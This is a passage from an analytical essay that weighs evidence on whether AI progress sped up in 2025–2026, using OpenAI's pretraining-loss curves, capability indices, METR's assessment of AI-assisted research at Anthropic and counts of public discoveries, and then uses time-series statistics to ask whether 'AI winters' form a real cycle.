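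Splitting the data by company allows a similar check on the ECI, and this is probably the best reply to the objection. If the apparent acceleration came from the scale being stretched above about 130 points, rather than from a real change at a particular time, every company should appear to speed up as it passed that score. OpenAI did, and Anthropic, which reached 130 in June 2024, went from 11 points a year before then to 13 over the next 15 months. A stretched scale could explain a change of that size, but is unlikely to explain one from 8 to 15. The check is limited by the uncertainty in Anthropic's starting score. Claude 2's interval runs from 113 to 124, so the earlier pace could have been anything from 7 to 18 points a year.

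This check does not rule out a narrower version of the objection, that progress outside programming and mathematics may not have sped up as much. Epoch AI itself says that the three measures that accelerated concentrate on those two fields, where a computer can easily check the answers and reinforcement learning therefore works well. Measuring pretraining loss instead avoids the choice of benchmarks. But as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so it would miss an acceleration that came from there.

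A more direct test would be to recalculate the ECI using only benchmarks older than the models they scored. Nobody seems to have published such a recalculation. The critic expects that it would make the acceleration only slightly smaller.

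## The accelerations reported in 2026

In November 2026, METR reported two further accelerations: a sharp bend in OpenAI's pretraining loss and Anthropic's models improving twice as fast as before. Both findings come from a small number of models over about a year, so a one-off gain could easily look like a lasting change of pace. METR has also counted public discoveries, such as software vulnerabilities and mathematical proofs, which provide a rough check that doesn't depend on AI benchmarks.

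### Two lines through OpenAI's losses

OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on a fixed sample of its own code. Log-perplexity, or loss, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next (Raschka, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026). GPT-4o's loss was about 0.904, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a summary of Kaplan's article on the subject. This means that the geometric mean of the probabilities GPT-4o gave to the correct tokens was e^−0.904, or about 40%.

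Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two connected lines to these losses for METR. One can write such a fit as

L(t) = a − b₁t − (b₂ − b₁) × max(0, t − τ)

where τ is the date of the break, b₁ is the yearly fall in loss before it and b₂ is the yearly fall after it. The best fit put the break in February 2026, with b₁ at 0.022 and b₂ at 0.156, which is 7.1 times as steep. A fall of 0.022 raises the typical probability of the correct token by about 2%, and a fall of 0.156 raises it by 17%. On these lines, the loss fell by about 0.12 in the nine months to November 2026, compared with about 0.07 in the previous three years.

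The steep line is based on very little data. Seven OpenAI models with known losses, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, came out before the break, so probably no more than six of the 13 came after it. The equation has four adjustable numbers, including the break date, which the analysts chose because it fitted best. Three of the earlier models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, also hardly count as separate observations. Their losses are 0.904, 0.904 and 0.902, as one would expect if OpenAI built them on nearly the same base model.

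METR got factors of about four to ten when it fitted the trend in other ways, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The factor is unstable because it is the later slope divided by an early slope that is close to zero. If the later slope stays at 0.156, an early slope of 0.039 gives a factor of 4 and one of 0.016 gives nearly 10. The difference between the two slopes is a better summary because it changes much less, from 0.12 to 0.14 a year.

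One model could account for much of that range. GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876 in February 2025, so the loss fell by about 0.035 a year between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. But Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss despite coming out almost three years apart. Giving GPT-4.5 more weight in the early trend line makes that line steeper and the later acceleration look smaller.

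METR left out an unreleased internal model. The omission didn't create the bend, because that model's loss was even lower than the loss of GPT-6.2 Astra, the latest released model on OpenAI's chart.

### Whether the measure is sound

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's chart is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely but possible, and notes that OpenAI calls the sample of code small. A small sample matters less here than on most tests because OpenAI scored every model on the same code, so an unusually easy sample would lower all the losses together.

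A more serious concern is that OpenAI switched tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for the switch. If the new tokenizer divides the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token contains more to predict, and a model that predicts the code exactly as well as before has a loss per token of 0.95 instead of 0.90. That would hide about two years of progress at the early rate. This error would make the early line too flat and the factor of seven too high. It couldn't explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI later switched to a tokenizer that produces shorter tokens.

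The choice of training data could also affect the later part of the curve. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of each year's public data and each year's public model design, from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data had reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better designs by a factor of 3.7. They measured this with ten benchmarks because they thought loss on a fixed dataset was an unfair way to compare models trained on different data. OpenAI's chart shows that comparison. If OpenAI put more code into its training data in 2026, its models would predict code better without necessarily improving as much at anything else. Raschka mentions adjusting the share of code in the training mix as one of the unglamorous ways developers may still find gains.

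### A backlog that looks like a new slope

Scaling laws make the steep line more surprising. Each tenfold increase in compute removes a fixed share of the reducible loss, so if compute grows steadily, the loss should fall by a little less each year. With fivefold growth a year and the exponent of 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured, the reducible loss falls by about 14% a year. A fall of 0.156 would require a reducible loss of 1.1, which is more than the total loss of about 0.9. With Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent of 0.154, it would require a reducible loss of about 0.7. Neither exponent comes from OpenAI's code, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that OpenAI either increased its compute unusually fast or made better use of it.

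In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) offers an explanation that involves no lasting change of pace. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026 it finished a model code-named Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw estimates that GPT-6.2 Astra followed five or six months later. Outsiders think that the largest training runs take three to four months, so OpenAI had time to fix its problems, apply the accumulated research and then scale up in a few overlapping steps. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this explanation, but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat" and criticises METR for leaving it out.

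Clearing a backlog of improvements can look like a change in the slope of the trend. Suppose the best loss a company could achieve falls by 0.01 every quarter. The company keeps up until quarter 3, fails to improve its models until quarter 12, then clears the backlog in three quarters.

| Quarter | Achievable loss | Company's loss | Steep line continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.97 | |
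| 8 | 0.92 | 0.97 | |
| 12 | 0.88 | 0.97 | |
| 13 | 0.87 | 0.93 | |
| 14 | 0.86 | 0.89 | |
| 15 (latest) | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 17 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| 19 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.69 |

An analyst who sees only the company's losses up to quarter 15 finds that they fell by an average of 0.0025 a quarter, then by 0.04 in one quarter. Progress seems to have sped up sixteenfold, although the achievable loss fell at the same rate throughout. By quarter 17, the two explanations predict clearly different losses.

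In this example, the average fall over the whole record, 0.15 in 15 quarters, equals the underlying rate. The same calculation gives a rough prediction for OpenAI. METR's two lines together imply a fall of about 0.19 in four years, or 0.05 a year. Over the next year, the loss should fall by about 0.05 if gw is right and OpenAI has cleared its backlog, or by about 0.16 if the steep line continues. An intermediate result would be harder to interpret, because part of the backlog might remain or the underlying pace might have risen as well.

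The losses of OpenAI's models give gw some support. GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5, so the first part of the steep fall only returned OpenAI to a loss it had already reached in early 2025. But the drop from GPT-4o's loss to GPT-4.5's accounts for only about 0.03 of the 0.12. The rest took OpenAI below any loss it had reached before, and counting it as backlog requires assuming that OpenAI had the necessary methods earlier but couldn't yet use them.

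Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute instead of dates. If the 2026 models lie on the same curve as the earlier ones, OpenAI just made up for lost scaling. If they lie below it, OpenAI's data or algorithms improved. Even then, the plot would not show whether the improvements came from two years of human research, as gw thinks, or from recent work by AI.

A backlog at OpenAI shouldn't affect another company's loss, so Anthropic's curve, which Kaplan published on 4 December, provides a different test. According to Techkoll, METR thinks that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. Part of the difference seems to be that Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. This fits gw's account of a stall at OpenAI, but that stall can't explain why Anthropic's loss started falling faster.

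Each company measures loss on its own code, so the levels are not comparable between companies. According to oaoage, Kaplan thinks the slopes are comparable. That seems only partly right, because the same improvement in a model may reduce its loss less on repetitive code that earlier models could already predict well.

### Why capability did not bend with the loss

If the fall in loss reflected a general acceleration, it should also appear on capability scales. But neither the ECI nor METR's own index, the METR Capability Index (MCI), has a break at that time. The MCI comes from the update by Kinniment and colleagues. Both indices measure models that can write as much as they need before they answer.

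Loss and capability had stopped moving together before 2026. The table lists losses next to scores on the AECI, Anthropic's variant of the ECI, as oaoage reports them.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Capability rose 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while loss hardly changed. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts code much better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss misses much of what makes models capable.

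This explains how capability can rise while loss stays flat, but not why capability growth didn't speed up when the loss fell. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, loss fell by 0.028 and capability rose by 10 points. At that rate, the 0.12 fall in loss since February 2026 would correspond to a gain of about 40 points, whereas Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year gives only 10 or 11 points in nine months. Two models are far too few to establish how many points a given fall in loss corresponds to, but the gap is large enough to need an explanation.

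In a METR research note on 5 December, which Techkoll summarises, Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for example by reasoning at length before they answer. Progress in this skill can raise benchmark scores even if the base model predicts text no better. The balance between this skill and the base model's ability to predict text has varied across OpenAI's models over time.

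Suppose that better base models added 2 points to the index in 2025 and better use of output tokens added 12, and that in 2026 these numbers were reversed. The index would rise by 14 points in both years, although the loss curve would bend sharply between them.

A weakness of this explanation is that one source of progress has to slow down just as the other speeds up. This could happen because both compete for the same researchers and compute, and a company may move its effort from one to the other. The explanation is a hypothesis in a METR note, and METR reviews its notes less thoroughly than its reports. Researchers could test the hypothesis by limiting every model to the same small number of output tokens. If Kinniment and her co-authors are right, scores under that limit should rise faster in 2026 than before.

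dprkay suggests that the indexes may also be biased towards straight lines, because people design new benchmarks in response to the latest models and developers train their models with benchmarks in mind. If so, the ECI's steady rise is weaker evidence against an acceleration than it looks.

### Anthropic's faster pace

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measures progress on a capability scale instead of by loss. It concludes that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's help with research probably caused most of the acceleration and saw no bottleneck that would stop it from continuing, according to Mowshowitz.

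METR had more access than outside researchers usually get. It quotes 11 Anthropic researchers, and its main chart shows AECI scores for internal models as well as public ones. But Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help its competitors. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its conclusions depended on them, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

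Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, reports that Anthropic did not let METR assess how the company divides its computing power between capabilities and safety research. METR also could not publish Anthropic's estimate of how much progress came from fundamental algorithmic advances and how much from better training methods. That estimate would have been useful here, because an advance in one training method could be a one-off gain.

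Outsiders can therefore check the change of pace much better than its cause. Anthropic's best score on the public ECI has risen 1.8 times as fast since September 2025 as before, or 1.3 times if the data end just before Claude Fable 5. Both ratios are within METR's interval. Even the unredacted evidence might not settle the cause. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

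### A jump, a steeper slope or both

Anthropic's scores can also be described by a jump combined with a slope that less than doubles. In early November, dprkay redrew METR's chart in several ways with the help of Claude Opus 5.5. Following the largest family of models at each date, first Opus and then Mythos, gave a jump and a 1.63-fold increase in slope. Delaying the change of slope until ten weeks after the early version of Mythos Preview gave a factor of 1.69. METR had argued against a jump with no change of slope, but that argument doesn't rule out a jump combined with a change of slope.

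The next table shows why these descriptions are hard to tell apart with only a year of data. METR's faster trend is about 29 points a year, so if the pace doubled, it was previously about 15 points a year. In the second row, the jump and the change of slope both come after five months. The size of the jump is illustrative.

| Description | Gain after one year | Gain after two years |
|---|---|---|
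| Slope rises from 15 to 29 points a year | 29 | 58 |
| Jump of 8 points, then a slope of 24.5 | 29 | 53 |
| Jump of 14 points, slope stays at 15 | 29 | 44 |

All three give the same gain after one year. After two years, a pure jump is easy to tell from a doubled slope, but the mixed case differs by only 5 points, which is often about the width of the ECI's 90% interval for a single model.

Two of the internal models on METR's chart also add little evidence about the slope. They have the same dates as public models and scores within 1.7 points of them, which is about three weeks of progress at the faster pace. dprkay takes them to be versions of the same pretrained models as the public ones.

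The acceleration remains when Mythos is left out. The remaining models, mostly from the Opus family, improve by 34.8 points a year in the recent period, faster than the 27 to 29 points of the Mythos line. Those two lines can't both continue for long, because Opus would overtake the larger and more expensive Mythos. dprkay suspects that the smaller models are partly catching up by learning from Mythos's outputs, which would be another temporary gain. But the latest Opus model is already close to the Mythos line, so dprkay considers learning from Mythos only a partial explanation.

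dprkay's own conclusion is close to METR's: the pace is now about double, but for much of 2026 it was more like 1.5 times the old one. dprkay also allows that the pattern may be noise that happens to match what people expected, since the error bars are very large.

### How much AI contributed

An acceleration at a company that uses AI heavily was not necessarily caused by AI. Another possible explanation is that Anthropic's training compute started to grow faster. METR is confident that it did not, although dprkay points out that this might not rule out one unusually large model.

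Hiring is another possible explanation. Two of the 11 researchers METR quotes mentioned it, one as the biggest factor and the other as one of the two biggest. dprkay guesses that the number of capability researchers is growing by a factor of 1.5 to 2 each year. Steady growth in staff would normally sustain the existing pace rather than double it, but a burst of hiring in 2025 could have contributed. Another researcher preferred an explanation that doesn't involve AI, but Anthropic redacted it.

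In the most developed alternative, nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic got its boost from reinforcement learning about a year after OpenAI did. Nobody credited OpenAI's 2024 speed-up to coding agents, because the agents were not yet good enough. A company's progress can therefore double without much help from AI.

The loss curves provide a partial test of this idea. If reinforcement learning, which barely changes the loss, were the only cause, Anthropic's loss should not have fallen any faster in 2026. METR thinks it did, though the change isn't clear. This is modest evidence that something else also improved. It doesn't show that this other factor was AI, because better data or a larger model would also reduce the loss.

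The timing counts against the view that AI caused the whole acceleration. METR dates the faster pace from October 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 came out the following month. dprkay expects a fairly long delay before a better model affects research, because researchers have to learn to use it and new models take time to train. For improvements to pretraining, the delay might be three to six months longer. If so, Opus 4.5 is very unlikely to have caused the first gains, and Mythos can't have. The timing is less of a problem if much of the early rise was a jump and AI's contribution grew later, as in dprkay's account.

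Researchers have been using more AI since then. dprkay reads an OpenAI chart as showing that heavy users at the company (the 90th percentile) doubled their token use between 10 July and 15 August, to about $7,500 a day. But spending doesn't measure how much AI helps researchers, and models released by October could have gained little from work done in August.

### A check from public discoveries

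If AI has greatly accelerated research, discoveries should also be coming faster outside the AI companies. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* looks for this in public records, most of them running to early August 2026. It tests every series for a break in January 2026, rather than searching each one for the date that fits best. METR had AI agents collect and analyse the data, and warns that some mistakes probably remain.

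The clearest change is in software vulnerabilities. The table covers three widely used programs and Microsoft's products. The fourth column adjusts for the unfinished year.

| Software | Disclosed in 2025 | Disclosed in 2026 | Yearly rate compared with 2025 | Share marked as AI finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8× | 42% |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11× | 46% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8× | 11% |
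| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5× | 1% |

These increases are too large to be due to chance, but the people who found the vulnerabilities credit AI with only part of the rise. Without the reports marked as AI finds, the yearly rate would still be about five times the 2025 rate for cURL and 2.5 times for Microsoft. Many people may use AI without saying so. Others may be searching harder by older methods because they fear that attackers have AI. Spending on finding vulnerabilities has also risen. Anthropic, for example, has promised up to $100 million of credits for finding and fixing them.

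Counting vulnerabilities also overstates their importance. In cURL, 12 of the 15 AI-marked reports were low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. According to the security company VulnCheck, the number of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited rose 10% in the first half of 2026, while the number disclosed rose 45%. Exploitation can lag disclosure by months or years, so that gap may narrow.

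Progress in mathematics is harder to measure. Monthly submissions in combinatorics to the preprint server arXiv rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, but the number of papers doesn't show how many discoveries were made. The number of solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős also increased in 2026, with many credited to AI, but it had increased in 2024 too, and METR has no good explanation for that earlier rise. The dates of the solutions are also unreliable. METR took them from the years of papers cited on a website, and the site's maintainer warns against using those years in this way.

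Lists of famous problems avoid the difficulty of deciding what counts as important, but they are short. Ben Green's list of 100 problems had 13 dated solutions from 2019 to 2025, just under two a year. Since Green's revision in December 2025, mathematicians and AI systems have solved two more and half of a third. At the old rate, three or more solutions in a year would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time. (These came in less than a year, which makes them somewhat more surprising.)

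Kahn reports that an unreleased Anthropic model proved the Riemann hypothesis in late November, which made METR's count out of date. The problem is on three of the lists METR used, including Hilbert's, where the last clearly dated solution had been in 1998. The evidence for an acceleration in mathematics is therefore stronger now than METR's counts suggest, although one proof is better evidence of how hard a problem AI can solve than of the rate of discovery.

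METR found no clear acceleration in optimization, which is the closest of the three fields to AI research. It looked at seven records, including the speed of training a small language model, the strength of the chess program Stockfish and the performance of Gurobi, a commercial program for planning and scheduling problems. Some of these could not have shown a recent change. Gurobi reports results once a year and had not yet reported any for 2026, and nobody had improved the record for compressing a fixed sample of Wikipedia since October 2023.

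Stockfish is more informative because testers play each development version 20,000 times against the same opponent on the same hardware, so they can measure small improvements accurately. Stockfish has gained about 50 Elo points a year since 2013 and shows no sign of speeding up. If AI had doubled that pace in January, the extra gain would have been about 30 points by August, enough to detect. But the developers have credited a language model in only one change to the program, so the trend may be steady just because they make little use of AI.

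The NanoGPT speedrun, the model-training contest, is closer to the work that METR assessed at Anthropic. After eight months with very little progress, improvements became more regular in September 2025. This was around the time of Anthropic's acceleration, but the five contributions credited to AI account for a fairly small share of the total improvement. Some of the other contributions may have involved AI without mentioning it.

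METR suggests that fields may differ because people spend more on AI in some of them, because some problems suit AI better, or because some records are more complete. In AI research, companies also have strong commercial reasons to keep improvements secret, as Anthropic's redactions illustrate. Anthropic has also limited how much Claude Fable 5 will help users build pretraining systems. Public records could therefore show little change while research inside the companies speeds up.

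## AI winters and the idea of a cycle

The accelerations reported in 2024 and 2026 took place over months. The cycle of booms and AI winters that people see in AI's history is an older pattern and takes decades. Anyone who believes in this cycle will expect another winter. That belief is sound only if the winters happened roughly as people describe them and, as a much stronger claim, recur with some regularity.

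### The usual story

Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, gives the conventional account of the first AI winter. Early AI relied on logic, which could not handle the complexity of real problems. In 1966 a US committee, ALPAC, judged machine translation a failure. In 1973 the British mathematician James Lighthill published a hostile survey of the field, and the first winter lasted from the mid-1970s to 1980. Most versions add that the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), cut its support.

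Expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, then revived the field. By typical estimates, investment reached about $1 billion in 1985. Some of it paid for Lisp machines, computers designed to run Lisp, the programming language most AI researchers used. General-purpose workstations from firms such as Sun soon overtook Lisp machines and cost far less, and expert systems proved brittle and expensive to maintain. The second winter had begun by the late 1980s.

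Sources disagree about the dates of the two AI winters. A 2014 version of Wikipedia's article *AI winter* gave 1974–80 and 1987–93, but a February 2024 version extended the second winter to 2000. Course slides from the University of New Hampshire give 1967–77 and 1989–2011. The midpoints of the two winters are 13 years apart in the 2014 version, 16.5 in the 2024 version and 28 in the slides, so the apparent length of the cycle can more than double depending on the source.

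### Growth during the first winter

In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (2023), a column in *Communications of the ACM*, the historian of computing Thomas Haigh argues that the first winter never happened. He starts with Lighthill's report, which he says Britain's Science Research Council commissioned specifically to justify withdrawing money from one controversial laboratory in Edinburgh. Lighthill (1972), in *Artificial Intelligence*, described his task more neutrally, as reporting how the field looked to a lay person after two months of reading. He supported work on industrial automation and on brain function, but opposed ambitious attempts to unite them in a science of machine intelligence. Haigh thinks it is unclear how, or even whether, this attack set off an international collapse in funding.

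He then looks at membership of SIGART, the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). It had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, after what should have been the coldest five years of the AI winter, it had 3,500. Growth had sped up from roughly 19% a year to 23%. ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, so the AI group's share of its members rose from at most 2.4% to 9%.

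Haigh's other series comes from Google's Ngram Viewer, which counts how often phrases appear in a large body of English text. Use of the term "artificial intelligence" stalled for a few years in the mid-1960s, supposedly a golden age for AI, and then grew steadily through the 1970s.

Both series measure interest in AI rather than funding. Joining a society costs far less than running a laboratory, and critics of AI use the phrase as often as its supporters do. Computer science was also expanding fast, with US universities awarding about six times as many bachelor's degrees in the subject in 1980–81 as a decade earlier. That expansion would have increased SIGART's membership even if AI had become no more popular, though it doesn't explain why SIGART grew so much faster than ACM.

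The best evidence for a first winter concerns funding. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) reports that most US federal support for AI came from DARPA and other parts of the Defense Department. Haigh himself reports that in the 1960s ARPA was said to spend more on AI than the rest of the world combined, mostly at MIT and Stanford. According to an article in Technology's Stories, the agency began cutting this spending at the beginning of the 1970s, once it was clear that the pioneers could not keep their promises. Haigh adds that in 1973 Congress barred ARPA from funding work without direct military relevance. With so few sponsors, a decision by one agency could have reduced total spending substantially while membership kept rising.

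These findings are compatible. A few famous laboratories and much of British AI probably did lose funding in the 1970s, while the wider community grew. Haigh suggests that the laboratories' experience came to be treated as the history of the whole field because their researchers and graduates were most likely to give keynote speeches and write memoirs. Plotting only the largest training runs creates the same selection problem. Galanos (2023) also urges historians to think beyond a division into winters and summers.

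Haigh calls his two series a first step. A year-by-year record of AI funding in several countries would be a better test. If it showed that total funding fell for most of the 1970s, it would restore support for part of the usual account of AI winters.

### The bust that did happen

Haigh accepts that there was a second winter, and in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (2024) he says it lasted about two decades, longer than most people say. Government money had again inflated the preceding boom. Japan's Fifth Generation computing project alarmed American politicians, and in 1983 DARPA launched the Strategic Computing Initiative, promising Congress military applications such as self-driving vehicles.

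The best-known expert system, XCON, configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). DEC claimed that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year, but by 1989 it had assigned 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems. Few other companies could afford that, and many found that they had to hire new experts for software that was meant to replace experts. DARPA gave up its flagship vehicle project at the end of 1987 and turned to high-performance computing.

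This time the measures of interest fell too. Combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s, according to Haigh's *Between the Booms* (2024). By 2010, "artificial intelligence" appeared in print less than a third as often as at its peak. Nobody from AI won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, between 1995 and 2010.

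| Measure | 1970s | After 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Cuts in Britain and at ARPA-funded laboratories | DARPA changed priorities and investors deserted start-ups |
| Community | SIGART membership nearly tripled, 1973–78 | Conference attendance fell until about 1999 |
| Mentions in print | Rose steadily | Fell by more than two-thirds by 2010 |
| Teaching | An elective in ACM's 1978 model curriculum | One of ten core subjects in the 1991 curriculum |
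| Technical work | Early expert systems, including Mycin and XCON | Bayesian networks, dictation software, cheque reading |

Even this winter was not universal. Haigh found no evidence that universities dropped AI courses or that established professors left for other fields in large numbers. In South Korea, AI publications and funding rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s. Histories in English have mostly covered the United States and Britain, so the worldwide pattern may look different once historians study more countries.

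### Money, labels and technical progress

Funding for AI can fall without a similar fall in the rate at which AI improves, as happened during the slump. In 1986 Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams published a method for training neural networks with several layers. Judea Pearl's 1988 book on Bayesian networks set out a systematic way for programs to reason with probabilities. IBM's speech researchers had replaced handwritten grammar rules with statistics, and by 1984 their system could transcribe speech with a 5,000-word vocabulary, but a mainframe needed all night to process one sentence. By the end of the 1990s, ordinary personal computers could transcribe continuous speech. Bell Labs' neural networks began reading cheques commercially in 1996.

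During the boom, by contrast, funding for expert systems grew rapidly. When the money ran out, the systems still had their main weaknesses, such as their inability to learn and their unreliability outside a narrow subject.

Researchers also changed what they called their work, which makes any series that tracks a label misleading. Counts of the phrase "artificial intelligence" fall when the work goes on under other names. IBM did not class its speech research as AI. In the 1990s, companies renamed rule-based automation "business logic". Neural network researchers preferred "machine learning", and by the 2010s their own conference, founded in 1987, was much larger than the main American AI meeting.

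Senator's counts of conference papers show the same effect on a small scale. In the early 1990s, expert systems disappeared from paper titles at the main American AI conference. At its sister conference for AI systems already in use, "expert" appeared in six of 30 titles (20%) in 1989 and four of 18 (22%) in 1996. Expert systems had gone out of fashion among researchers, but companies kept using them.

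Training compute doesn't show the winters either. Sevilla and colleagues found that it doubled about every 21 months from 1952 to 2010, a period that includes both winters. But their data include only 19 models from those decades, so a pause of several years could easily go unnoticed.

There was one well-documented slump in funding and attention, and an earlier episode that hit some laboratories much harder than the field as a whole. The next question is whether these two episodes can support the idea of a cycle.

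### Cycles from averaged noise

The economist Eugen Slutsky showed in 1927 that waves can appear in data with no cyclical cause at all. In the English version, Slutzky (1937), in *The Summation of Random Causes as the Source of Cyclic Processes*, took the last digits of numbers drawn in a Soviet government lottery and replaced them with running totals of ten digits at a time. He set 126 of these totals beside an index of English business activity from 1855 to 1877, and the two lines rise and fall in much the same way. (He was free to choose which stretch of the lottery series to show, so the resemblance should not impress anyone too much.)

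The waves come from overlap. A ten-year moving average of yearly noise x is

y(t) = [x(t) + x(t−1) + … + x(t−9)]/10

Next year's average includes nine of these ten values, so the correlation between neighbouring averages is 0.9. A high average is usually followed by several more high ones, so the line drifts up and down instead of jumping about.

A formula set out by Kedem (2019), in *Time Series Analysis by Higher Order Crossings*, gives the spacing of the waves. If a series has a normal distribution and a stable average, and r is the correlation between neighbouring values, the chance that the series crosses its mean in any one step is arccos(r)/π. Half of the crossings are upward, so the average time between upward crossings is

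T = 2π/arccos(r)

With r = 0.9, arccos(r) is 0.451 and T is 13.9 years. A ten-year moving average of pure noise therefore begins a new "boom" about every 14 years. According to the dates in Wikipedia's 2014 version, the two AI winters began 13 years apart.

| Years averaged | Correlation between neighbours | Years between upward crossings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no averaging) | 0 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 9.8 |
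| 10 | 0.90 | 13.9 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 19.8 |

The length of the wave depends only on how many years go into the average. The 14 years is a mean length. When the average is near its long-run level, it may cross that level several times in quick succession and then not again for decades, so someone looking for major waves would count fewer and longer ones. Slutsky likewise discarded small ripples before he measured his waves.

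Random events can produce apparent cycles even when nobody has smoothed the data. Barnett (2006), in *Chancing an interpretation*, distinguishes a "statistical" reading of Slutsky, in which the analyst's averaging creates the waves, from a "real" one, in which the economy itself adds up random causes. AI could plausibly do the same. A research programme runs for years, and a student who enters the field in an exciting year may stay for a decade, so the level of activity today partly reflects ten years of good and bad luck. The booms and slumps would then be real, and people would lose their jobs in the slumps. But their apparent regularity would still be an artifact, and the date of the last slump would not help predict events more than ten years after it.

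In the same year as Slutsky's paper, Yule described another way for noise to produce cycles, in which each value depends on the previous two. Pollock (2014), in *Cycles, Syllogisms and Semantics*, notes that the results can be regular enough to suggest a mechanical cause. Suppose y is the gap between AI funding and its normal level, and that each year funding repeats 81% of the previous year's change but also moves 19% of the way back to normal:

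y(t) − y(t−1) = 0.81[y(t−1) − y(t−2)] − 0.19y(t−1) + e(t)

Investors who follow the trend push funding too far, and the correction then overshoots in the other direction. After a single shock, funding swings with a period of 13.9 years. Each swing is about a quarter as large as the one before, so it takes new shocks to keep them going.

This equation describes a real mechanism with a natural period, while Slutsky's average has no such mechanism. Yet Kedem's formula gives 13.6 years between upward crossings for one and 13.9 for the other, so we can't tell them apart by counting booms.

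### Long swings

Economists have had a similar dispute. Simon Kuznets believed he had found long swings in economic growth, typically lasting about 20 years. Howrey concluded in 1968 that these swings were artifacts of Kuznets's data processing, according to Pollock.

In the usual description of the method, Kuznets took five-year moving averages to remove short business cycles, then calculated the difference between averages ten years apart. If a wave repeats every ten years, the two averages are identical and cancel out. If it repeats every 20 years, one average falls on a peak when the other falls on a trough, so the difference is large. The procedure makes a 20-year wave about 1.8 times as tall and removes five-year and ten-year waves. Since random data contain some fluctuation at every length, the output would show swings of about 20 years even if the economy had no tendency to produce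 them.

Pollock objects to calling some results like this "spurious", because a filter can only amplify fluctuations already in the data, though he tolerates the word in Kuznets's case. The distinction between creating and amplifying fluctuations matters little to anyone predicting the next swing, because the filter determines which fluctuations stand out.

Subtracting a straight trend line can also create a false cycle. As described earlier, a random walk treated this way seems to have a cycle about 0.83 times as long as the record. Nelson and Kang also found that the effect hardly changes if successive steps of the original series are correlated. If some measure of AI activity followed a random walk from 1956, when the field got its name, an analyst in 1990 would tend to find a cycle of about 28 years. An analyst in 2026 would tend to find one of about 58 years, whereas a real cycle would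 stay the same length as new data arrived.

Winters 13 years apart are too close together to come from this effect alone in a 70-year record. The single long wave between the booms of the 1980s and 2020s is more suspicious because it spans more than half the record.

Pollock doesn't think such arguments rule out the business cycle. An economy rebounds from limits on capacity and demand, which a random walk does not do. He suggests that the comparison with a random walk starts to fail once the detrended data contain more than two or three major cycles. By this rough standard, a random walk is not yet a poor description of AI's history.

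### How many winters would be enough

Two winters give only one interval, which cannot show whether intervals tend to be equal. A third winter would allow a comparison, but two similar intervals would be weak evidence of a cycle. If winters started at random, with the same small chance every year, the longer of two successive intervals would still be no more than 1.5 times the shorter 20% of the time.

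With four winters and three gaps, the probability that the longest gap is within 1.5 times the shortest by chance falls to about 4%. That might start to be persuasive evidence for a cycle, provided that nobody adjusted the dates afterwards. But because researchers can currently start the first winter in either 1967 or 1974, the calculation would greatly overstate that evidence.

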